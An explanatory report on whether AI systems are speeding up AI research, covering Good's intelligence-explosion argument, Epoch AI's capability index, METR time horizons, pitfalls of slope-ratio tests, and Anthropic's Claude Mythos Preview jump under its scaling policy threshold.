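# AI's part in AI research, and why no takeoff has yet been observed

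## How AI systems take part in AI research, and what a takeoff would be

AI companies use AI systems to help build their next ones. Their agents, which are language models inside software that lets them edit files and run programs over many steps, now write code, launch experiments and monitor training runs. If better AI speeds up AI research, and faster research produces better AI, then progress might keep accelerating. People have argued since the 1960s about whether this would happen. A takeoff is a lasting rise in the rate of AI progress caused by AI's own contribution to AI research.

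No published measurement has yet shown a takeoff. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) applied an economic model to the existing data and estimated that the feedback was too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

### The loop from one model to the next

A company's research staff work with agents that run on its trained model to look for better algorithms, meaning ways of training that reach the same capability with less computing power. The company then uses these algorithms and a large amount of computing power (training compute) to train a more capable model. The staff put the new model to work as agents, and the process repeats.

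Cunningham and colleagues treat this as two production steps. In the first, human labour and AI capability produce algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. In the second, algorithmic efficiency and training compute produce AI capability. Algorithmic efficiency can change a great deal. The training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

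Both steps also need things that better algorithms do not supply: compute for experiments, chips to run agents, and data for training. A shortage of any of these can hold up the rest. The loop can also run through money, because a better model earns more revenue, which buys more chips. A company could speed up this way even if its agents added nothing to the research, so it is hard to tell from rising capabilities alone what caused them.

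### One experiment in six phases

Research covers many kinds of work, and agents are much better at some than at others. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, broke the job at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. It sorted the tasks into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

A team might, for example, train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Someone might suspect that the team wastes computing time on problems the model already solves every time, and want to try dropping them.

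First, someone has to decide that this idea should get chips before the twenty others on the list. An agent can draft the list, but a person picks. This fits OpenAI's own logs, from which *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output of OpenAI's agents in August 2026. An agent can then write up two training runs that differ only in the filter, but a person has to notice what is wrong with the plan, such as giving both runs the same number of training steps instead of the same computing power. The idea is meant to save chips, and a comparison at equal steps would give a clear result without showing whether it does.

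Agents now do most of the building. An agent writes the filter and the code that scores the two models, and a person reviews the work. The agent then launches the runs, watches for trouble and restarts whatever crashes, while the person mostly waits. Keeping the runs going can be hard. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a routine upgrade there that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than access to the cluster. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag in about two hours, a task that Anthropic says would normally have taken two to three days.

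Suppose the filtered run finishes two points ahead. The agent can compute that and draw the graph. Is the gain real? It might be luck, or the test might happen to contain only the sort of problem that survived the filter. A person decides whether to believe the result or pay for three more runs. This judgement about which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to stop goes by the name of research taste, and Anthropic counts it as an area where people still have the advantage. Last, the agent writes the memo, and a person takes it to the meeting that settles whether the filter goes into the main training run. (Agents may have no use for memos among themselves. Epoch AI concedes that a task list drawn from human work could miss how AI systems end up doing research.)

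The person in this story works only a few hours, but the project stops whenever that work is late. OpenAI expects this to get worse as automation continues, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of researchers' effort and becoming the important bottlenecks.

### Four claims that sound alike

"AI is building AI" can mean that AI helps with research, that AI does most of the research, that AI progress is speeding up, or that it will keep speeding up by itself. Evidence for each of these claims is weak evidence for the next.

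AI can help with research without doing most of it, as chatbots did in 2023 when they produced short snippets of code that engineers pasted into an editor. Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 2, AI gives a real speed-up, but a person still directs and reviews everything. A company could have all its tasks at 2, and AI would still not be doing most of its research.

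Even if AI does most of the work of AI research, progress may hardly speed up. Suppose a project takes ten days, with four spent on coding, five on waiting for training runs and one on making decisions. If agents cut the coding time to nothing, the project still takes six days. The team is then only about 1.7 times as fast, although agents do nearly all the work that people used to type. This assumes there are spare chips for the extra experiments. If the cluster was already full, the projects have to queue. Even a real increase in research effort may not speed up progress if the problems get harder. Cunningham and colleagues point out that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort. A company that doubles its effort might therefore only keep up its old pace.

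Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI systems doing research, such as companies hiring people, buying chips or occasionally finding a better method, and a speed-up of this kind is not a takeoff. For example, capability scores rose somewhat faster after September 2024 than the earlier trend implied. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, think the likely reason was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

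A speed-up caused by AI can still run out. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and give the example of kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's arithmetic on the chips. If kernels already work at 50% efficiency, agents can at most double it. Alternatively, progress may move to a faster pace and stay there. That would count as a takeoff, but not as self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing power. Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on how strongly each step of the loop responds to the step before.

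The term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion because people use it for almost any point on the scale. In the loose sense, AI systems improve their successors, which already happens. In the strict sense, they do so without people. Anthropic uses the strict sense, and wrote in 2026 that "We are not there yet." Even the strict sense doesn't imply any particular speed, since a system could design and train its successor without human involvement and still take longer than today's teams of people and AI systems.

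### Good's argument for an explosion

A well-known argument that automated research would lead to runaway progress comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". History of Information reprints the passage in *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

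The first part of Good's claim follows from his definition, but "unquestionably" is justified only if the improvements do not shrink too quickly from one round to the next. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next manages 2.5%, and so on forever. Every machine designs a better machine, as Good said, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection in economic terms, arguing that ideas may become harder to find or some other input may become the bottleneck.

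The bottleneck half of the objection seems especially awkward for Good because his definition covers only intellectual activities, and running ten thousand chips for a month is not an intellectual activity. A defender could reply that a clever enough machine would need fewer experiments. It probably would, but whether the objection holds depends on how many fewer, which can't be determined from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the idea of recursive self-improvement, also came to frame the issue in terms of growth rates, asking how much a mind improves when it applies its thinking to improving itself.

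### Two yardsticks for capability

Any claim about the rate of progress needs a scale, and most of the debate leans on two.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that Epoch AI works out from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. It drew on 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. Single benchmarks wear out, since after a year or two the best models all score near 100%. So Epoch AI borrows a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability C, each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and a computer finds the values that best fit all the known results under one formula:

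expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the score climbs from there. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model that goes from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same gain should take it from 25% to 72%. In this range, one ECI point therefore raises the expected score by about two percentage points on WeirdML and nearly five on ARC-AGI. On a test that is far too easy or far too hard for the model, it adds almost nothing.

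The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Only comparisons are meaningful, including comparisons of slope. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a change in the yearly gain indicates faster or slower progress, but the yearly gain alone means nothing. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling on the other measure.

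That yardstick is the time horizon, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long a human expert takes on each task in a collection. It then has the model attempt each task (about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*) and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. For example, a hypothetical model that succeeded on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of half an hour.

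A two-hour horizon means that the model can replace two hours of human labour at the given success rate. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, a misreading that METR (2026) has tried to correct. When the horizon doubles, the model succeeds equally often at tasks that take humans twice as long, whether the step is from ten minutes to twenty or from eight hours to sixteen. A steady doubling time therefore counts as steady progress, even though the number of hours grows exponentially. Faster progress would show as a shorter doubling time.

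### A higher level or a steeper slope

A new model can score far above the old trend even if progress afterward is no faster than before. The invented index scores below all start by rising ten points a year, then diverge after year 1.

| Path | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| One jump, then the old pace | 100 | 110 | 128 | 138 | 148 |
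| A steeper slope that holds | 100 | 110 | 125 | 140 | 155 |
| A slope that keeps rising | 100 | 110 | 125 | 147 | 180 |

In year 2, the path with the single jump has the highest score, but it then returns to gaining ten points a year. The two paths that accelerate are lower, and nobody could yet tell them apart. They pull away from the single-jump path and from each other only in years 3 and 4.

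The usual test is the slope ratio, the recent rate of gain divided by the earlier rate. For the path with a steeper slope that holds, the ratio is 15 divided by 10, or 1.5. The ratio depends on the year from which the analyst starts counting. Measured from year 1 to year 4, the path with the jump gains 38 points in three years, for a ratio of almost 1.3, but measured from year 2 its ratio is 1. The table also does not show what caused the gains. The steeper slope would be a takeoff only if AI's own research produced it, and the rising slope would be self-sustaining only if it kept rising while staff and chips stayed constant.

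Real scores are noisier than these. Ho and colleagues tested how well a slope comparison detects acceleration in simulated data. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, it detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. It also falsely detected acceleration in an average of 38% of the simulations that had none, and they advise treating a detection as a reason to look for other evidence.

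Time horizons have a similar weakness. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that uncertainty about how long tasks take humans inflates the 50% horizons of the most capable models in particular. Correcting for this might cut those horizons by 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no cut to one of 60%. If the time estimates were off by the same factor for every task, the doubling time would not change, but an error that falls mainly on the newest models distorts the end of the curve, where a takeoff would first appear. The forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable curves to METR's data. All four fit about equally well and are similar for the past, but their forecasts differ widely.

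## How fast AI capability has risen since 2023

The best score on the ECI rose by 40 points, from 126 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 166 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Very little of that rise came in the first year. The pace roughly doubled during 2024, and models released since then have kept close to the new rate.

### The index from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

Epoch AI fits two straight lines to the scores of record holders, the models that scored highest when they came out. The line for ordinary language models, from GPT-4 to early 2025, rises by 6 points a year, while the line for reasoning models, from September 2024 onward, rises by 14 points a year. The table lists some of the record holders and the value of the relevant line on each model's release date. Astra's score is from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

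| Model | Released | ECI | Line on that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 123.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 129.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 131.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
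| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 |

Epoch AI fitted the second line before Astra came out, and Astra landed within a point of it. (The match is a little less exact than it looks. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as results come in, and a model's score can move by about a point between editions.)

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed the bend in April 2024, when the frontier's growth rate rose by 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15. That is a slope ratio of 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the two newer lines. GPT-4 probably explains much of the difference. It started three points above its line, and starting a line with an unusually good model makes its slope shallower. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. Claude 3 Opus then overtook it by a third of a point. The earlier analysis went back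 to December 2021, so it included the weaker models before GPT-4, though Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

The bend in April 2024 may reflect the release of the first reasoning models that September, with the date pulled earlier by the method used to find it. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, from Epoch AI, compared several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four capability measures it examined, and the best fit across those three was two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started above the old line and then climbed faster. On the newer figures, the initial jump was 4.7 points, or almost nine months of progress at the old pace. A curve that can bend but not jump has to steepen before the jump to reach the scores that follow it. The reasoning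 line, extended backwards, meets the other line in early February 2024, seven months before anyone could use a reasoning model.

It is unclear whether progress has sped up again since then. The frontier gained 16 points in the thirteen months from GPT-5 to Astra, or about 15 a year. Measuring from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, two months later, gives 17 a year, but that overstates the pace because the best model was then two points below Epoch AI's trend line. Another speedup would also take time to detect. The line reaches about 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for the next record holder. If the pace had doubled on the day Astra came out, a model released on December 31 would score about 175, which is still inside that range. Several high scores in a row would suggest a change sooner than one would, but a few months of doubled progress could easily look normal.

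### Time horizons and their doubling times

METR's time horizons also rose faster from 2024, but estimates of how much faster differ a lot. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-measured 14 models on a new collection of tasks and found shorter doubling times for recent years.

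| Period | Doubling time | What one hour becomes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | about 3 hours |
| 2023 to late 2025 | 131 days | about 7 hours |
| 2024 to late 2025 | 89 days | about 17 hours |

These figures describe different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but extrapolating from any one of them can mislead. The 89-day figure rests on less than two years of models, and reasoning models arrived in the middle of that period. If horizons jumped at that point, as the ECI did, a line fitted to the whole period treats part of the jump as steady growth, and the distortion is larger for shorter periods. METR's later note on its modelling assumptions lowered the newest horizons by up to a fifth, which would slightly lengthen the shortest doubling-time estimate. When Epoch AI looked for a single bend in METR's series, it found one in October 2024 with a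 speed-up of only 40%, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

The ECI offers a rough check. At five points per doubling, a gain of 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. The old pace of 8 points a year is one every seven and a half months. Both are close to METR's figures for the matching periods, but some agreement was inevitable because the five-point rule comes from comparing the two measures on the same models. A doubling time of a little over four months is probably the best single estimate for the period since reasoning models arrived. The 89-day figure would require the ECI to rise by about 20 points a year, which it hasn't done.

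### Why one test can leap while the index does not

Individual tests can make the rise look much more dramatic. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that the leading systems' scores rose on three of them during 2025. Scores went from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields; from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days; and from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions.

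Over roughly the same months, one test score rose fivefold, another rose from 75% to 85%, and the best ECI score rose by seven to eight points. The fivefold rise looks like an explosion and the smaller one like a slowdown, but the formula behind the index can account for both. For an ECI rise of that size to produce the three test results, the tests would need slopes of about 0.24, 0.14 and 0.08, which is close to the range of slopes from WeirdML to ARC-AGI.

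The effect is stronger over several years. In an invented example, a test has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.21, and the frontier gains exactly 14 points every year.

| Year | Frontier ECI | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 132 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 146 | 5% |
| 2 | 160 | 50% |
| 3 | 174 | 95% |

Progress continued at a constant speed, but scores on this test alone would show a standstill, then a breakthrough, then a plateau. The index avoids this problem by relying on whichever tests still separate the current models, so a leap on one of them changes the combined score very little.

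An average can hide a speed-up in one field, though. Epoch AI also scores mathematics and software engineering separately. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, as Lee reports, but scored 164 in software engineering, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Software engineering matters more for AI research than mathematics contests do, and a takeoff that began there might take some time to raise the overall index.

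### Whether AI caused the bend of 2024

The timing is strong evidence against the idea that AI sped up its own development in 2024. Models released in the middle of that year came from research done in the months before, when the best tools researchers had were GPT-4 and its close relatives. METR puts GPT-4's 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes. A tool like that can save an engineer some typing and looking things up. It might do so fifty times a day, which a time horizon doesn't capture, but even that is far from doubling a research organisation's output. Agents were still unreliable at longer research work well after the bend. In March 2026, they succeeded at only 23% of tasks of two to four hours at OpenAI.

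The rival explanation is that companies had found a new method, reinforcement learning for reasoning, and were scaling it up from almost nothing. According to Bengio and colleagues, every major general-purpose model now goes through such training, and the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs. The gains were also most striking where answers are easy to verify, as one would expect if they came from practice on problems with checkable answers. This explanation does not require AI to have helped with the research.

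A boost from a small base should run out at some point. Suppose a company spends 1 unit of computing power on reinforcement learning for every 100 on the rest of training, and then multiplies the 1 by ten every year. After two years it spends 100 on each. The reinforcement learning has grown a hundredfold while the total bill has only doubled, from 101 to 200. But the third year's tenfold increase would take the bill to 1,100, and after that reinforcement learning can hardly grow faster than the company's whole budget. These numbers are invented, and a company that started from a smaller share or grew it more slowly would have longer. Still, they suggest a boost that lasts a few years and then fades, unless someone finds another method. (Bengio and colleagues think more such methods remain to be found.)

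By September 2026, two years after the first reasoning models, the rise in ECI scores showed no sign of slowing. Either the boost from reinforcement learning was continuing or something else had begun to replace it, possibly AI's own contribution to the research. If the effect of reinforcement learning was shrinking while the help from agents grew, the two together could produce a line as straight as the one Epoch AI found. Nobody can separate the two effects using public scores alone, because doing so requires data from inside a company.

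### A second speed-up, inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with the company's internal figures and staff. Its main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimated that since October 2025 the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and judged that AI was likely responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026.

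This finding goes further than any earlier published measurement, and it qualifies the claim that none has shown a takeoff. If METR is right about the cause and the faster pace lasts, Anthropic is in a takeoff by the definition used here. The finding is also stronger than it first appears. For its overall estimate, METR compared the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, which already includes most of the effect of the 2024 bend, so it found a second speed-up. METR also thought other causes still played a large role in late 2025, which fits poorly with the idea that AI was already driving progress in early 2024.

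Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Anthropic's pace could double while the industry's trend line stayed straight partly because METR counted models the public has never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Anthropic was also catching up, and a company's gains don't move the frontier until it passes the leader. At the end of September 2025, its best public model scored 146.9 on Epoch AI's index, three points behind GPT-5. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took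 the lead with 162.5. Anthropic had gained almost 16 points in a little over eight months, but the first three only brought it level with a competitor. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks much of the company's public acceleration came from catching up.

### Where the measurements give out

METR's tasks are no longer hard enough for the newest models. If a model passes nearly everything, there are few failures from which to estimate its horizon, and the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks. Cotra (2026) describes the problem from inside METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Long tasks are scarce, and METR has often had to guess how long they would take a person because nobody has been timed doing them.

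Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and the time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve. Taken at face value, that is a doubling every two months. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the result is compatible with anything from almost no progress to a thirteenfold gain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's earlier trend, reached that limit in the spring of 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities of public models were also getting harder to measure.

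Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. To time a two-week task, METR has to pay a skilled person for two weeks, and it needs to time several people to get a reliable average. The ECI has a different weakness, which better tests would not fix. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of capability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. The frontier's score rises in a straight line, by 14 points a year, because of the formula that Epoch AI chose. Another formula could rank all the models in the same order and still make the line curve upward.

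Companies' records of real work avoid the shortage of long tasks, because researchers give agents such tasks every day. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. This means the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is consistent with either the old pace or the new one.

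Naam reads the same company's records more pessimistically. He calculates that OpenAI's agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time, roughly a thirtieth of the length predicted from capability scores. A constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam argues that the gap is growing, and that the OpenAI figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If he is right, capability is both lower and rising more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. The best models still fall short on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

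## The Claude Mythos Preview jump and whether AI assistance caused it

Anthropic started publishing its own capability index, the AECI, in April 2026, when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored well above the trend that earlier Claude models had followed for two years. Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, mainly because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the model's safety report, the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic argues that people, not AI, made the advance.

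The cause of the jump mattered because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, sets a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, roughly to two years' worth in one year. Anthropic was therefore looking for a doubling of pace caused by AI.

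### The size of the jump

Anthropic used Epoch AI's formula for the ECI with different data. It combined about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and fitted them all on one scale. Few benchmarks and models appear in both the public and the private data, so the two are only loosely linked and AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores. To check whether the pace of progress had changed, Anthropic kept only the Claude models that had set a new company record, each in its best setting. It then fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to the scores after it.

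The clearest figure for the jump comes from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview. A line through the eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. At that rate, 5.8 points takes 0.43 years, or about five months, so the line would have reached Mythos Preview's early April 2026 score in early September.

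Opus 4.6 had come out two months before Claude Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend line, Anthropic made about seven months of normal progress in those two months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the blogger Todd put the figure at six months.

The score itself is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. When Anthropic refitted the index in June, the model scored 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. An error of that size in the jump would put the lead anywhere from about three months to about nine. Anthropic calculated the interval by refitting the index a hundred times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so it shows how much the score depends on which of them are included. The interval doesn't account for bias in the whole collection, because if the benchmarks as a whole favor things Mythos Preview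 happens to be good at, the random samples will too. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

### Why the slope ratio ran from 1.86 to 4.3

Anthropic tried three places for the break and found that the slope after it was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The second increase is larger because the later break spreads the same jump over less time.

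A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose every model up to the break is exactly on a line that rises s points a year, and the new model arrives t years after the break with a score g points above that line. It has gained s·t + g points, where the old pace would have given s·t. So:

slope ratio = (s·t + g) / (s·t) = 1 + g / (s·t)

The ratio is larger when less time has passed since the break. With a jump of 5.8 points and an old pace of 13.6 points a year, the formula gives these results.

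| Time from the break to Mythos Preview | Points gained | Points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.1 | 48 | 3.6 |
| 4.5 months | 10.9 | 29 | 2.1 |
| 12 months | 19.4 | 19 | 1.4 |

The top two rows correspond to breaks at Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. They differ somewhat from Anthropic's ratios because real models scatter around the line and Anthropic refits the index as new results come in. A ratio of 4.3 therefore means that one model came out well above the line soon after the previous record, not that Anthropic had started to progress four times as fast. "About five months ahead" describes the jump better than any of the ratios.

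The newest model can also appear to break from the trend simply because it is the newest. To check for this, Anthropic refitted the index for each earlier release using only the data available at the time. It also left out groups of benchmarks and models. It still concluded that its trajectory had bent upward, though the size of the bend varied a lot with the data and the method.

### Anthropic's reasons for not crediting AI

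The most direct evidence came from interviews. Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to particular research advances and talked to the people involved to confirm that they had made those advances without much help from the AI models of the time. It considers the details sensitive and did not publish them, though it gave outside reviewers more information. It conceded that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

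The dates are consistent with the interviews. Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, nineteen days after the release of Opus 4.6. Most of the research behind it must have happened before that release, when the best tool available was probably Opus 4.5 or a weaker model.

Anthropic also argued that a model's score reflects the tools people used to build it, so any help from Mythos Preview itself could appear only in the scores of later models. This is true, but it rules out only Mythos Preview as a cause of the jump. Earlier models could still have caused it.

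Mythos Preview's possible effect on later models was a fair concern. One outside tester gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview found four of them, while Opus 4.6 found two. Judging by people's times on a simpler version, an experienced engineer would have needed between several days and a week to do the same. But the problem had a clear score and quick feedback, which make this kind of research unusually easy to automate.

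Another reason was that Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in staff productivity would less than double the overall pace, because research also needs computing power. Technical staff had reported a gain of about that size from Mythos Preview.

The last reason was that early reports of AI breakthroughs looked weaker once Anthropic checked them. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution that was smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind. For some apparent discoveries, a person had specified the approach and Mythos Preview had executed it reliably. In other cases, credit became harder to assign once Anthropic had the full timeline. Anthropic admits to some selection bias, because it concentrated on positive claims. Checking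 those claims can easily reduce the credit given to AI, but it can't find cases where AI helped and nobody noticed.

### The survey on replacing a junior researcher

Anthropic asked 18 people about the strengths and limits of Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. According to Todd, nobody had thought Opus 4.6 could do this.

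Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not hold those discussions this time. The respondents also listed the model's weaknesses, including managing a vague task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities, research taste and checking results.

Eighteen answers are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they concern what the finished model could do, not how Anthropic built it. Replacing one junior employee is also far less than replacing the whole research staff. Still, five of the 18 thought that a replacement for a junior employee had arrived or might be three months away, and such a replacement would have greatly changed how the company works.

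Anthropic had to rely on opinions like these because it could no longer use its tests to rule out a large speedup in research. It used to give models a set of research tasks and treat failure as proof that they could not speed up research much, but recent models beat the best human results on nearly all of those tasks. The decision rested mainly on the judgement of the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who relied on conversations with employees and on how the model performed in daily work. Anthropic published some examples of the model's poor research judgement to show what the officer had in mind. It concluded that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones, but held this "with less confidence than for any prior model".

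### How far the reasons go

Anthropic set the threshold, holds the data, interviewed its own employees and judged the result. The company had a motive to find that the threshold had not been crossed, because crossing it would have called for stronger safeguards. The employees also had a motive to understate AI's contribution, since few researchers would want to tell their employer that their best idea came from a chatbot.

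Even if researchers answer honestly, interviews could also miss AI help that is spread thinly over many tasks. Suppose agents write a researcher's experiment code, so she tests twelve ideas in a quarter instead of eight, and the ninth idea works. If someone asks where the idea came from, she will correctly say it was hers, but without the agents she would have reached it about five weeks later. To measure the time saved, Anthropic would need records of how many experiments its teams ran and how long each one took.

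But small speedups across many tasks are a poor explanation for a sudden jump. Agents had been improving for two years, while the index rose in a nearly straight line. If they were speeding up all of the research a little, the line should have steepened gradually, over several models. A five-month lead that appears between one record and the next suggests a sudden cause, such as a new method or a much larger training run. This argument doesn't rely on confidential evidence, and it probably supports Anthropic's conclusion better than the interviews do.

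Anthropic's conclusion was also only that AI had not doubled its pace, and most of its reasons would hold just as well if AI had made the company 1.3 times as fast. METR later gave other causes a large role in late 2025, when much of the work on Mythos Preview must have taken place, but it did not rule out some help from AI, so a smaller speedup remains possible.

### Todd's four explanations

Todd considered four possible causes of the jump: chance or catching up, an unusually large training run, general agentic skill, and AI-assisted research. He thought the first two were the most plausible but that none could be ruled out.

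The jump may have been chance, or Anthropic catching up. One high score hardly changes a trend, and Anthropic had been behind its competitors on the ECI. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale and got about 161 for Mythos Preview, though Todd had heard that even this was slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line for the whole industry was between 159 and 160 that day, so by this estimate Mythos Preview was roughly on trend.

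Todd guessed that the two indices disagreed because Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks. But one of his readers pointed out that Naam's figure comes from Anthropic's own scores, so the choice of tests can't explain the difference. Anthropic had been trailing, so its large improvement was only an ordinary advance for the industry as a whole.

**An unusually large training run.** Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggested to Todd that it was about five times as large. Scaling up this much brings forward capability gains that would otherwise have come later, but no company can make its models five times larger every two months, so progress should slow again afterward. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, another blogger, thezvi, saw support for this explanation in Opus 4.7, a smaller model that scored almost exactly on the earlier trend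 line. Mythos Preview scored above the line, and size was the obvious difference between the two models.

Anthropic credited research advances instead. Both explanations could be right if, for example, the advances made a larger model worth training. METR's later finding that training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration is some evidence against the size explanation, but it covers the whole year, so one early run could still have been an exception.

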